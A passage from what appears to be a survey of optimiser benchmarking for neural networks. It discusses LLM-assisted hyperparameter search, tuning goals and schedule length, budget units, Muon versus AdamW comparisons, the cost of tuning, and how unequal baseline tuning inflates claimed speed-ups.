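CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moves and reshapes that distribution towards settings that perform well. In Centaur, a language model is given this distribution and can replace about 30% of the settings CMA-ES proposes. When the language model chose values on its own, it settled early in a small region and barely improved on the starting point. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, free code editing reached 0.9770, about the same as TPE, and Centaur reached 0.9739, the best average in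 the study. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they used very different budgets. LLMTuna's searches had at most 30 trials, while most searches by Ferreira and colleagues had 300 or more. A language model's general knowledge of training should help most in the first few trials, when a standard method has few results to work from. That early advantage matters less over hundreds of trials. Tuning curves for search methods may therefore cross, as they do for optimisers.

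A language-model searcher makes an optimiser benchmark's tuning protocol harder to specify. Each proposal depends on all earlier trials, so the best-of-$k$ formulas do not apply. The search also depends on the prompt. Stern and colleagues told the model which three hyperparameters usually matter most, and in some experiments they also gave it the history of searches at smaller scales. Those earlier trials count as tuning, even if the later search finishes quickly.

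A language model's training data also probably contains far more about AdamW than about an update rule published last month. This could give an established baseline better early trials than a new optimiser, even if both get the same number of trials and equally wide ranges. A user with the same tool would have the same advantage, so a benchmark of practical usefulness might reasonably include it, but it would bias a study of the update rules themselves.

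## The goal of tuning and what is held equal

Two methods may not be comparable even with equally good search spaces and the same number of trials, because the result also depends on how the researcher picks the best trial. Suppose a researcher tries two settings of one optimiser for 100,000 steps each. The first reaches an error of 23% at step 60,000 and finishes at 22.9%. The second reaches 23% only at step 90,000 but finishes at 22.4%. The researcher would keep the second setting if the goal is the lowest error, but the first if the goal is to reach 23% quickly. If a new method is tuned for speed and its rival for low error, the new method may therefore appear faster even if its update rule is no better.

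Dahl and colleagues conclude that two results are comparable only if both come from tuning for the same goal. That goal can be the shortest time to a given error or the lowest error within a given time.

### AdamW tuned for two run lengths

Dahl and colleagues demonstrated the problem using only AdamW. They tuned it twice for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, once for runs of 186,666 steps and once for runs of 233,333 steps, which is 25% longer. Both searches used the same 100 quasirandom settings from the same search space, with a warm-up and a cosine schedule scaled to the planned length of the run. The same setting performed best in both searches, so the two tuned versions differed only in their planned length. Dahl and colleagues then trained each version with 20 seeds.

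The median error was 22.7% for the short runs and 22.6% for the long ones. This 0.1-point difference is hard to detect given the spread between seeds described earlier. However, the long runs look clearly slower on a plot of error against steps.

Longer runs look slower because the cosine schedule spreads the learning rate's decay over the planned length of the run. The winning setting had a warm-up of 5% of the run. Halfway through the short run, its learning rate is at 54% of the peak, while the long run's is at 70% at the same step. At step 186,666, the short run's rate has reached zero and the long run's is still at about 11% of its peak. The long run spends more steps at high learning rates, where noise in the gradients keeps the error up, and gets most of its final improvement later.

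Suppose the long run is a published baseline. The designers of a new optimiser reach an error of 22.7% in 186,666 steps and report that their method needs 20% fewer steps than AdamW. AdamW could have reached that error in the same number of steps with a shorter schedule, but the researchers who published the baseline had no reason to try one. They wanted a low error, and training for many steps is the easy way to get it. A longer baseline would make the new method look even better, because the extra steps would hardly change the baseline's error.

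This example shows that changing only the schedule length can produce a 25% speed-up, but it covers one update rule on one workload, so it doesn't show how many published speed-ups arose this way. To rule out this explanation, researchers can rerun the baseline with its schedule shortened to the length at which the new method reached the target.

### Loss curves before the learning rate has decayed

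The same problem affects loss curves from a single comparison. If two optimisers train for the same number of steps, their final results may be comparable, but their results halfway through may not be. Dahl and colleagues plotted two ResNet-50 runs that finished with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The curves crossed several times, and the run that finished ahead was behind for much of training. They report that such crossings are easy to find among the best trials of almost any large search.

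Rankings can also change while the learning rate decays. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed more than once during this period. Early results tended to exaggerate the gaps between optimisers and sometimes showed the reverse of the final order. Changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too high. The paper therefore recommends comparing only the weights saved at the end of training.

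*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tuned a separate cosine schedule for each of six training lengths for language models. For the smaller model, which had 150 million weights, the lengths ranged from about 3.3 billion tokens (roughly, word fragments) to 32 times as many. Partway through training, runs tuned for a long length had a much higher loss than runs tuned to finish at that point. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) had also found that, at any given step, the cosine schedule that ended there gave the best result.

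A training run can also do without a planned length. Meterez and colleagues also trained with a constant learning rate and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out much of the noise that learning-rate decay would otherwise remove. They picked the hyperparameters at four times the shortest length and continued the same run. Up to the longest length, its loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the separately tuned cosine runs. With such runs, a benchmark could compare optimisers at any point in training. So far the evidence covers only AdamW without weight decay, on models of 150 and 300 million weights.

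Mid-run comparisons can sometimes be reliable, though. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) ranked warm-up lengths before and after the learning rate decayed, using 128 branches from runs of a model with 100 million weights. The order mostly stayed the same, and where it changed, longer warm-ups ranked higher after the decay. But all the runs used AdamW, so the result is only weak evidence about comparisons between update rules.

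Two optimisers with the same learning-rate schedule can still have different effective schedules, because the effect of a step depends partly on its size relative to the weights, and the weights may grow or shrink during training. *HyperTransfer* (2026) compared Muon with MuonH, a variant that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. Both learning rates were set to fall to 10% of their peak, but Muon's effective rate fell to about 4.7% on average, so its effective schedule did not match MuonH's. This is a reason to tune the final learning rate separately for each optimiser.

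### Steps, data, time and trials

A fair comparison also needs a shared budget, and researchers can measure that budget in several units:

| Held equal | Differences that remain |
|---|---|
| Steps | Data and time used per step |
| Data | Time and arithmetic per example |
| Arithmetic operations | Memory access, communication, use of parallel hardware |
| Wall-clock time | Quality of the code, suitability of the hardware |
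| Trials | Cost of each trial, quality of the search space |
| Total compute, including tuning | How often users will reuse the setting |

Whether a benchmark holds steps or time equal can decide the result. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) calculates two gradients per step instead of one, to find weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. When Dahl and colleagues combined it with Adam, it reached the target error on six of eight workloads within the allowed number of steps, but on only one within the allowed time. On ResNet-50, a SAM run took almost twice as long as an AdamW run with the same number of steps.

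Wall-clock time is closest to what users care about, but it is awkward to measure. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) point out that it can vary between runs on the same machine, and that many researchers share clusters with mixed hardware. They propose multiplying the number of steps by the average time per step on one reference machine, which gives a time in hours that anyone can calculate, wherever the training took place.

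Kaddour and colleagues also recommend setting the learning-rate schedule in the same unit as the budget and comparing results only when the budget runs out. Suppose two methods each train for 100,000 steps and end with the same loss, but one takes 80 hours and the other 100. The 20-hour difference may overstate the first method's advantage, because at hour 80 the slower method has completed only 80,000 steps and its learning rate has not finished decaying. With a schedule that ended at 80,000 steps, it might have reached a similar loss in the same 80 hours.

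The size of the budget matters as well as its unit. One method they tested was layer stacking, which starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make it deeper during training. These are its scores on a set of language tasks, after training the T5 language model for three lengths of time:

| Training time | Standard training | Layer stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
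| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

Layer stacking was well ahead of standard training after six hours and slightly behind after 24. Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the standard deviations at 24 hours are 0.1 and 0.2, so standard training's lead at that point is probably real. Both methods had a fresh schedule for each budget, so incomplete decay cannot explain the change.

### Muon and AdamW at equal data and equal time

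Muon is a good test of these distinctions because it does extra work at every step. It puts each momentum matrix through several rounds of matrix multiplication (Newton–Schulz iteration). Akhtar and colleagues compared it with AdamW on four small workloads, by both data and time.

Two of the workloads trained language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million weights for 5,000 steps. The other two trained a Vision Transformer with 2.7 million weights for 100 passes through CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. One used a balanced version of the dataset, and the other used a long-tailed version in which the largest class had 450 examples and the smallest had four.

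For each optimiser and workload, they tried 23 settings in short runs with one seed. Twelve came from an initial grid, six from extending its edges, and five from a final check of more extreme values. They then trained the chosen setting at full length with five new seeds. For each seed, the Muon and AdamW runs started from the same weights and used the same data order. All runs used one A100 GPU, and the Muon runs used the standard single-device code.

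The main measure was the average height of the validation loss curve, which the researchers call the area under the curve, or AUC. If $L(x)$ is the loss after $x$ units of data or time, and $H$ is the point where the comparison ends, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}(H) = \frac{1}{H}\int_0^H L(x)\,dx .$$

Lower is better. The table gives Muon's improvement over AdamW as a percentage, so negative numbers mean that AdamW did better:

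| Workload | Muon's training speed, relative to AdamW | AUC, equal data | AUC, equal time | Validation loss at the end of equal time | Test loss after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 38% | 3.3% | −7.0% | −3.6% | 4.8% |
| Larger language model | 47% | 4.5% | −3.4% | −0.7% | 7.0% |
| Balanced photographs | 34% | 17.0% | 19.7% | 39.7% | 11.5% |
| Long-tailed photographs | 41% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 41.1% | 26.0% |

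When trained on equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs, across every workload. When given equal time, Muon still did better on images but did worse on language. The optimiser step took 56–70% of Muon's training time, compared with 6–9% of AdamW's. On images, Muon's gain per example was large enough to make up for the extra time.

The equal-time results need care because of the schedule problem described above. Each comparison ends when AdamW's run does, since its run is always the faster one. By then AdamW's learning rate has finished decaying, but Muon has completed only 38% of its steps on the smaller language model and 47% on the larger one, and its learning rate is still at about 76% and 63% of its peak, respectively. Muon would probably have reached a lower loss if its schedule had been set to end at that point. On the larger model, AdamW's final lead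 of 0.7% is also within the margin of error, so a matching schedule could well reverse it.

On images, the bias may instead favour Muon. AdamW's final test loss on the balanced photographs was 2.81, and Muon's was 2.49. If AdamW's validation loss was similar, a 40% advantage means Muon's loss was about 1.7 when AdamW finished, well below Muon's final loss. Both optimisers therefore seem to have overfitted in the later passes through the data, and AdamW had made about three times as many passes by the time of the comparison. A shorter AdamW run might have narrowed the gap.

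The tuning goal also favoured the comparison at equal data. Akhtar and colleagues chose every setting by its AUC at equal data, then used the same settings to judge performance at equal time. Tuning for the best result in a fixed time might have led to different settings. AUC is also a debatable goal because a fast start improves it, and Dahl and colleagues argue that improvements confined to the early part of training are irrelevant in most cases.

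### How far the timing results generalise

Akhtar and colleagues say that their timings do not establish a ranking for larger models or better code. The language models processed only 4,096 tokens per step and saw at most about one token per weight over the whole run. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated 73% of the smaller language model's weights and 58% of the larger one's, because Muon does not apply to the tables that convert tokens into numbers. The researchers chose the settings with a single seed, and the largest gain comes from one artificially unbalanced dataset.

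Other measurements suggest that Muon's slowdown is much smaller in large-scale training. Each step's Newton–Schulz computation depends on the size of the weight matrices, so a larger batch spreads it over more examples. In *Spectral Allocation* (2026), this computation took 8.8% of the time of each training step for a model with a billion weights and a batch size of 1,024. On a mid-sized Vision Transformer, *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured Muon's speed at 77% of AdamW's on one dataset and 90% on another. *DMuon* (2026) describes code for training on many processors that kept Muon's average step time within 2% of AdamW's.

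With Muon's overhead at 2%, comparing it with AdamW by data or by time gives almost the same result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares optimisers by tokens on the grounds that good code can keep the extra time below 10%. That is reasonable for judging the update rule, but someone training a small model with only the standard code will see a larger slowdown.

### Regret with few trials

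As mentioned earlier, Muon loses more than AdamW when a user can try only a few settings. Akhtar and colleagues call this loss regret. Let $A_1,\dots,A_{23}$ be the AUCs of the 23 settings in random order, and let $A^*$ be the lowest of them. The expected regret with $b$ settings is

$$R(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\min(A_1,\dots,A_b)-A^*}{A^*}\right].$$

For example, if a pool has three settings with AUCs of 4.0, 4.2 and 5.0, their individual regrets are 0%, 5% and 25%. The expected regret is 10% with one random setting and 1.7% with two. Averaged over the four workloads, the results were:

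| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Regret compares each optimiser with its own best setting, so an optimiser with higher regret can still give a better result. Combining regret with the earlier table gives a rough comparison of the results themselves. On the smaller language model, Muon's best AUC at equal data was 3.3% lower than AdamW's, but with one random setting each, Muon's higher regret outweighs this advantage and puts it about 2% behind. With five settings each, Muon is about 2% ahead. On images, Muon is ahead even with one setting. These estimates are only a guide because they apply average regrets from short runs to full-length results.

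These regrets also depend on the pools, because adding several bad learning rates to either pool would raise that optimiser's regret without changing its update rule. Giving each optimiser 23 trials did not mean giving them equal tuning time. If Muon's trials were as slow as its full runs, AdamW could have tried between 49 and 68 settings in the time Muon took for 23.

### Who pays for the tuning

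Most comparisons count only the compute used in the final training run, although finding its settings may have taken far more. The main comparison in *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), a study of Shampoo and related methods, took about 2,300 runs. These used 60,000 hours on one type of processor and 127,000 hours on a newer type, not counting exploratory experiments. Ordinary users would not repeat all of these runs, but they would still need a way to get settings.

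Whether to add the cost of tuning depends on how often the user will train with the result. Suppose an established optimiser needs 10 trials to tune, and a new one needs 30 but makes each run 20% cheaper. Measure cost in runs of the established optimiser, and let $n$ be the number of training runs after tuning. The totals are then

$$10 + n \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,(30+n) = 24 + 0.8\,n .$$

The new optimiser becomes cheaper after 70 runs. Someone who trains once pays 11 with the established optimiser and 24.8 with the new one, while someone who trains 200 times pays 210 and 184. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two optimisers reach the same error.)

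Xiong and colleagues propose separate tests for two kinds of user. The first test is for someone with an unfamiliar task and optimiser, and counts all the time spent on tuning. The second is for a service such as a search engine, which retrains its model every day or week on new data with the same settings. The quality of the best settings then matters more than the effort of finding them, but they also have to keep working as the data changes. In the second test, the researchers therefore tune on part of a dataset and then train on all of it with the same settings.

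Tuning effort can be measured in trials or in time. Teja S and colleagues count trials because their method of estimating the expected best result requires independent trials. Their conclusions also held when they measured time. For optimisers whose steps take very different amounts of time, as in the Muon study, counting trials would leave out much of the difference in tuning effort.

Developers of large models can reduce the compute needed for tuning by doing it on small models. If each trial in the example took a hundredth of the compute of a full run, the new optimiser would save compute overall from the first full run. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes a search like this that narrows the range of settings each time the model's width doubles. The ratio of the search's compute to that of one full training run grows at most with the logarithm of the final width.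 The saving depends on the small model's settings also working well for the large one.

A more direct way to report the trade-off is to state how long it takes for tuning to pay for itself. *ATTUNE* (2026) does this for settings that affect only the speed of training, such as how to divide the work among processors:

$$\text{payback days} = \frac{\text{processor-hours spent on tuning}}{\text{processors}\times 24\times\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\text{gain}}\right)} .$$

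If tuning takes 2,400 processor-hours and makes a job on 100 processors 25% faster, it saves as much processor time as it used when the job would otherwise have taken five days. The same arithmetic would work for optimiser settings, but the gain is harder to measure. A short test can measure how fast a program runs, but finding out whether an optimiser reaches a given loss sooner usually takes complete training runs.

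A comparison that leaves out tuning can lead a practitioner with a new task and one model to train to the wrong optimiser, so the total compute should include tuning. Tuning compute hardly matters to a team that will reuse a setting hundreds of times. Many other users can start from good AdamW settings that somebody else has already published for a similar model. This is an advantage of AdamW for them, but it comes from other people's past tuning and would shrink if a newer method had an equally long record.

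## Unequal tuning and claimed speed-ups in language models

Published AdamW settings can make a poor baseline. Researchers who introduce an optimiser tune it on their own workload but often copy AdamW's settings from an earlier paper that used a different model, dataset or batch size. The speed-up they report for the new method then includes the effect of unequal tuning.

Write $L_B$ and $L_N$ for the final losses of the baseline and the new method as measured, and $L_B^*$ and $L_N^*$ for the losses they would reach with good tuning. The measured advantage has two parts:

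$$L_B - L_N = (L_B^* - L_N^*) + \big[(L_B - L_B^*) - (L_N - L_N^*)\big].$$

The part in round brackets is the real advantage, and the part in square brackets is the tuning gap. This gap is zero if poor tuning raises both losses by the same amount, so a fair comparison does not need perfect settings.

Papers on language models usually report a speed-up, meaning how many times as much data the baseline needs to match the new method's loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss caused by unequal tuning can look like a large speed-up. In one series of runs described below, AdamW's loss fell by 0.035 when the amount of data doubled. If poor tuning had raised AdamW's loss by 0.035, a new method no better than well-tuned AdamW would have looked twice as fast.

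### Two optimisers for very large batches

LARS and LAMB are variants of momentum and Adam, respectively, that normalise the step separately for each layer. Their designers wanted to train with very large batches, which let many processors share the work of each step. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced LAMB, reported cutting the training time of the language model BERT from three days to 76 minutes with batches of more than 32,000 examples. It also claimed that Adam could not match LAMB at batch sizes above 16,384.

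In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tested whether the standard methods needed only better tuning. The best LARS results came from MLPerf, a competition between computer systems whose entrants had worked hard to find fast LARS settings for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Nobody had published a serious attempt to match those results with a standard optimiser.

The researchers tuned Nesterov momentum from scratch at a batch size of 32,768 using a series of quasirandom searches. They also copied tricks from the LARS code, such as leaving some of the network's parameters out of the L2 penalty. Both methods trained for 2,512 steps and had a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs each. LARS reached the target of 75.9% in 35 of its runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

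A second Nesterov configuration stayed as close as possible to the LARS settings, but it needed a different warm-up. These are the median accuracies with two warm-up shapes and all other settings unchanged:

| Warm-up | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate rises in a straight line | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Learning rate rises slowly, then faster | 75.92% | 75.69% |

When the two methods share the same warm-up, one of them misses the target, and which one depends on the warm-up chosen. For BERT, Nado and colleagues found that Adam did better than LAMB at the largest batch sizes, including 65,536. They had not tuned the standard and specialised methods with equal effort, so they do not conclude that the standard methods are superior. But their results remove the main evidence that large batches need a special optimiser.

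### Claimed and measured speed-ups over AdamW

Many papers have reported that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten such methods against a carefully tuned AdamW. Their models had about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. The training data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight.

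The first phase of their search covered eight of AdamW's hyperparameters and accepted a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. On the 300-million-weight model, the search started at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up to 2,000 steps reduced it to 3.282, and halving the batch size reduced it to 3.263. Muon reached 3.224 on the same model, so its lead over AdamW would have looked almost twice as large without these two changes.

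To calculate speed-ups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss for each model size,

$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. They then solved for the amount of data at which AdamW would match the other method's loss, and divided this by the data the other method had used.

No method reached a twofold speed-up. The table shows four of the claims. Sophia uses estimates of the curvature of the loss, MARS corrects each gradient to reduce noise, and SOAP runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system derived from Shampoo's matrices.

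| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Measured speed-up | Suggested reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion weights | Low AdamW learning rate, poorly shuffled data |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for methods that rescale each weight separately | Low AdamW learning rate |
| Muon | 2 in one study, 1.3 in another | Up to about 1.4 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights | Low AdamW learning rate, comparisons before the rate had fully decayed |
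| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 300 and 520 million weights | Small changes to save memory |

Several of the papers that claimed a twofold speed-up over AdamW had trained AdamW with a learning rate of about 0.0006, following the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. SOAP's designers had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speed-up was among the closest to the measured value.

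Sophia's designers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data. Wen and colleagues found that this made high learning rates unstable, so the best rate in that software was much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. A baseline can be well tuned for its set-up and still be weak if another part of the set-up limits its performance.

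Copying settings between optimisers did not work well. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. Using the same value for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

### Larger models and longer runs

Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as the models grew. These are the differences in final loss:

| Weights | Lead at 1 × Chinchilla | Lead at 8 × Chinchilla |
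|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 0.004 |

On the largest model, doubling the data from four to eight times the Chinchilla amount lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035. A lead of 0.004 is therefore equivalent to roughly 8–10% more data, in line with the reported speed-up of 1.1. The lead made no visible difference to the model's abilities, as AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten language benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98%.

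That last lead is also about the size of the uncertainty in the tuning. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest model from smaller ones. When they checked the prediction for AdamW at the Chinchilla amount of data, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find. An error of that size at eight times the data would account for most of Muon's lead.

They also fitted curves to the losses of both optimisers and extrapolated to a model with 7 billion weights, where the curves predict that AdamW will be slightly ahead. For 140 billion tokens, their formulas give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This gap is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 and 0.005), so the predicted reversal is too small to be reliable. The shrinking lead is much better supported, because it appears in the measured losses at both amounts of data.

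Rankings also changed with the length of training. Muon was the best method on small models up to about four times the Chinchilla amount, after which SOAP and Kron, another method that multiplies gradients by matrices, caught up with or overtook it. At eight times the Chinchilla amount, either SOAP or Kron was ahead of Muon by 0.001 or 0.002 on each of the smaller models. These differences are below the 0.003 that the researchers required before changing a setting, so the safer conclusion is that Muon lost its lead, not that it fell behind.

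Such rankings can change with the choice of learning rate. The paper reports that NAdamW beat Muon on the smallest model at 16 times the Chinchilla amount of training data. According to its tables, NAdamW's loss of 3.200 was lower than Muon's 3.202 with one learning rate, but higher than Muon's 3.192 with another.

### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison and got different results. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 hours of processor time. On their largest model, with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly outperformed the other methods, including Muon and SOAP.

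The two benchmarks disagree less than this suggests, because Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix. The direct conflict is over MARS, which performed worse than Muon and SOAP in their experiments. They give batch size and tuning as the two main explanations.

Batch size does not seem to explain the success of MARS, though it may well explain other differences between the studies. MARS reduces gradient noise, which matters most when batches are small, and most of the runs by Semenov and colleagues on small models used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. But Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. It also came second on their 720-million-weight model, where each batch had a million tokens.

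The tuning explanation has more support. Semenov and colleagues tuned their hyperparameters on runs near the Chinchilla length, then mostly kept them for longer runs. When they later tried five learning rates on a small model with eight times as much data, the original rate was still good for most methods. But SOAP and Muon with full weight decay did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried. Wen and colleagues generally found that the best rates for their 520-million-weight model were between 0.004 and 0.008, which suggests that a wider range could have helped SOAP and Muon. They also tuned a separate learning rate for the weights that Muon leaves to AdamW.

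Nobody has run one study's settings in the other's software, so the cause remains uncertain. The studies also used different data and sequence lengths, with 512 tokens in one and 4,096 in the other.

Semenov and colleagues tested an earlier comparison in this way. SOAP's designers had reported that it beat AdamW in runs with a weight decay of 0.01 or less, a learning rate that fell to 10% of its peak, and an extra penalty on the size of the model's outputs. Semenov and colleagues trained a model with 583 million weights under similar conditions, but raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak, and removed the penalty. The losses improved, and AdamW moved ahead of SOAP. The earlier comparison had included a separate search for AdamW's learning rate, but this was not enough to make the result robust because the other settings came from popular software for training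 language models.

Weight decay alone could also change which optimiser performed best. On short runs, Lion with a decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual 0.1, but AdamW also improved with a decay of 0.5. The original version of Muon applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates, and adding weight decay improved Muon greatly at every model size tested.

### Scaled weight decay for Muon

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured the tuning gap directly for a proposed change to Muon's weight decay. If $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, ordinary decay with coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the weights by $1-\eta_t\lambda$. The proposed scaled decay multiplies them by

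$$1-\eta_t\lambda\,\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}},$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate. Both methods shrink the weights equally at the peak. Once the learning rate has halved, scaled decay shrinks them only half as much as ordinary decay does. Over a whole run with a cosine schedule, it applies about 73% as much decay in total.

The models were small mixtures of experts, networks that use only some of their weights for each token. The smallest had 1.9 million active weights. When both methods used the same learning rate and decay coefficient, scaled decay lowered the loss by 0.035 bits per byte, equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned both values for each method, the advantage fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, or a 1.03-fold saving. Unequal tuning therefore accounted for more than 90% of the original gain.

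The shared setting came from a rule developed for MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights, and it gave far too much decay for these small models. The best value of $\eta\lambda$ was 19% of the shared one for ordinary decay and 26% for scaled decay. Scaled decay won by so much partly because it applied less decay when both methods were applying too much.

### Why the product matters

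Xin searched over the learning rate $\eta$ and the product $\eta\lambda$, instead of over $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$. The product is the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights. At $\eta=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it is 0.002, so the effect of an old update fades over roughly 500 steps. In a search that varies $\eta$ with $\lambda$ fixed, doubling $\eta$ doubles the size of new updates and also makes old ones fade twice as fast.

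A simple calculation shows what the product controls. Suppose every update has length $C$ before multiplication by the learning rate and points in a direction unrelated to the current weights. Each step then adds about $\eta^2C^2$ to the squared length of the weights, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. These balance when

$$\lVert\theta\rVert^2=\frac{\eta C^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\eta C}{\lVert\theta\rVert}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

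Once training reaches this balance, the size of a step relative to the weights depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. With $\eta\lambda=0.002$, each step is about 6% as long as the weights, whether $\eta$ is 0.02 and $\lambda$ is 0.1 or the other way round. The calculation assumes random updates, which real updates are not, and short runs may end before the weights reach the balance. It still explains why good settings tend to lie along a diagonal in plots of $\eta$ against $\lambda$.

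This does not contradict Loshchilov and Hutter's finding that decoupled decay is easier to tune. Their original formula leaves the base learning rate out of the decay, so their coefficient corresponds to the product of learning rate and decay coefficient in the common version of AdamW. Because the common version multiplies the two, its good settings lie along a diagonal again.

### How much survives in larger models

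Xin repeated the comparison at two larger sizes, tuning only the product and fixing the learning rate at the value from the MAI-Base-2 rule. The first row of the table uses the same simpler search, so its tuned gap is 0.0036, not 0.0026. Gaps are in bits per byte.

| Active weights | Gap at the shared setting | Gap after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
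| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The surviving share doubled, partly because the real advantage increased and partly because the shared setting became less unsuitable as the models grew, which reduced the untuned gap. If that gap had stayed at 0.0350, the share at the largest size would have been 15%.

The evidence for a real advantage at the smallest size is good. Xin retrained both methods at their best settings with four seeds, and scaled decay did better every time, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.0018 to 0.0034. The evidence that the advantage grows with model size is weaker. It comes from three sizes, and the two larger ones have only one seed per setting. The tuned gap increased by 0.0015 between the smallest and largest models, about twice the standard deviation between seeds. Some of the best products also lay just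 outside the range searched.

The results show that a shared setting can exaggerate a gain more than tenfold. But the largest of these models has only 15 million active weights and 94 million in total, which is too small to establish what scaled decay would do for a model with billions of weights.

### Carrying settings up from small models

Researchers who tune small models to save compute need a rule for choosing the settings of larger ones. One approach is to fit a formula to the best values found at small sizes. Wen and colleagues used

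$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-A}D^{-B}+\beta$$

for each hyperparameter $h$ whose best value changed with scale, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. They estimated the four constants separately for each hyperparameter and optimiser, from 12 combinations of model size and data. AdamW had four hyperparameters that needed such a rule: learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size. Muon had only one, the learning rate.

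Another approach, maximal update parametrisation (muP), changes the network's initial weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay about the same as the layers get wider. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however wide the layer is. A unit with $n$ inputs adds up $n$ such changes, so if they all push in the same direction, its output changes by an amount proportional to $n$. Dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by $n$ cancels this growth. If the best rate for those layers is 0.01 at a width of 256, it would be 0.000625 at a width of 4,096.

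The right correction depends on the update rule, because different rules produce steps of different sizes. muP also relies on assumptions about the network, and it still requires tuning the small model well.

Any rule for choosing a large model's hyperparameters from small-model results is part of the tuning protocol. Two teams with identical results on small models can choose different settings for a large one if they fit different formulas. A rule can also be more accurate for one optimiser than for another, which leaves one better tuned than the other even if the small-scale searches were equally thorough.

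Xin measured this effect by using the two smaller models to predict the best products for the largest. The predictions were 1.3 times too high for ordinary decay and 1.5 times too high for scaled decay, which raised their losses by 0.0014 and 0.0020 bits per byte. Scaled decay's real advantage was 0.0051. If both methods had used the predicted settings, the errors would have partly cancelled, leaving an apparent advantage of 0.0045. The apparent advantage would have been 0.0065 if only ordinary decay had used its prediction, and 0.0031 if only scaled decay had.

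An extrapolated setting can also fail more badly. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, SOAP's loss on the 1.2-billion-weight model was 0.035 higher than AdamW's at the Chinchilla amount of data, but slightly lower with two, four or eight times as much. A poor prediction of the best setting or an unlucky run is a more likely explanation than a weakness in SOAP at that one amount of data, but more trials would be needed to confirm this.

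Optimiser rankings may not carry over to larger models even when the settings do. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers on language models with 60 million to one billion weights and found that the rankings changed with model size, the length of text processed at once, and the type of data.

### Tuning the baseline at full size

In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) avoid extrapolating the learning rate of the baseline, AdamW, where they can, arguing that fitted rules can be sensitive and introduce bias. They try several rates in complete training runs at each model size and keep the one with the lowest final loss. Their largest model, with 8 billion weights, needed too much compute for such a search, so they took its settings from earlier work.

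The other optimisers in their comparison inherit AdamW's learning rate through a method called RMS matching, which Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi language models, popularised. It rescales every update so that its typical entry is as large as AdamW's. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the rule is

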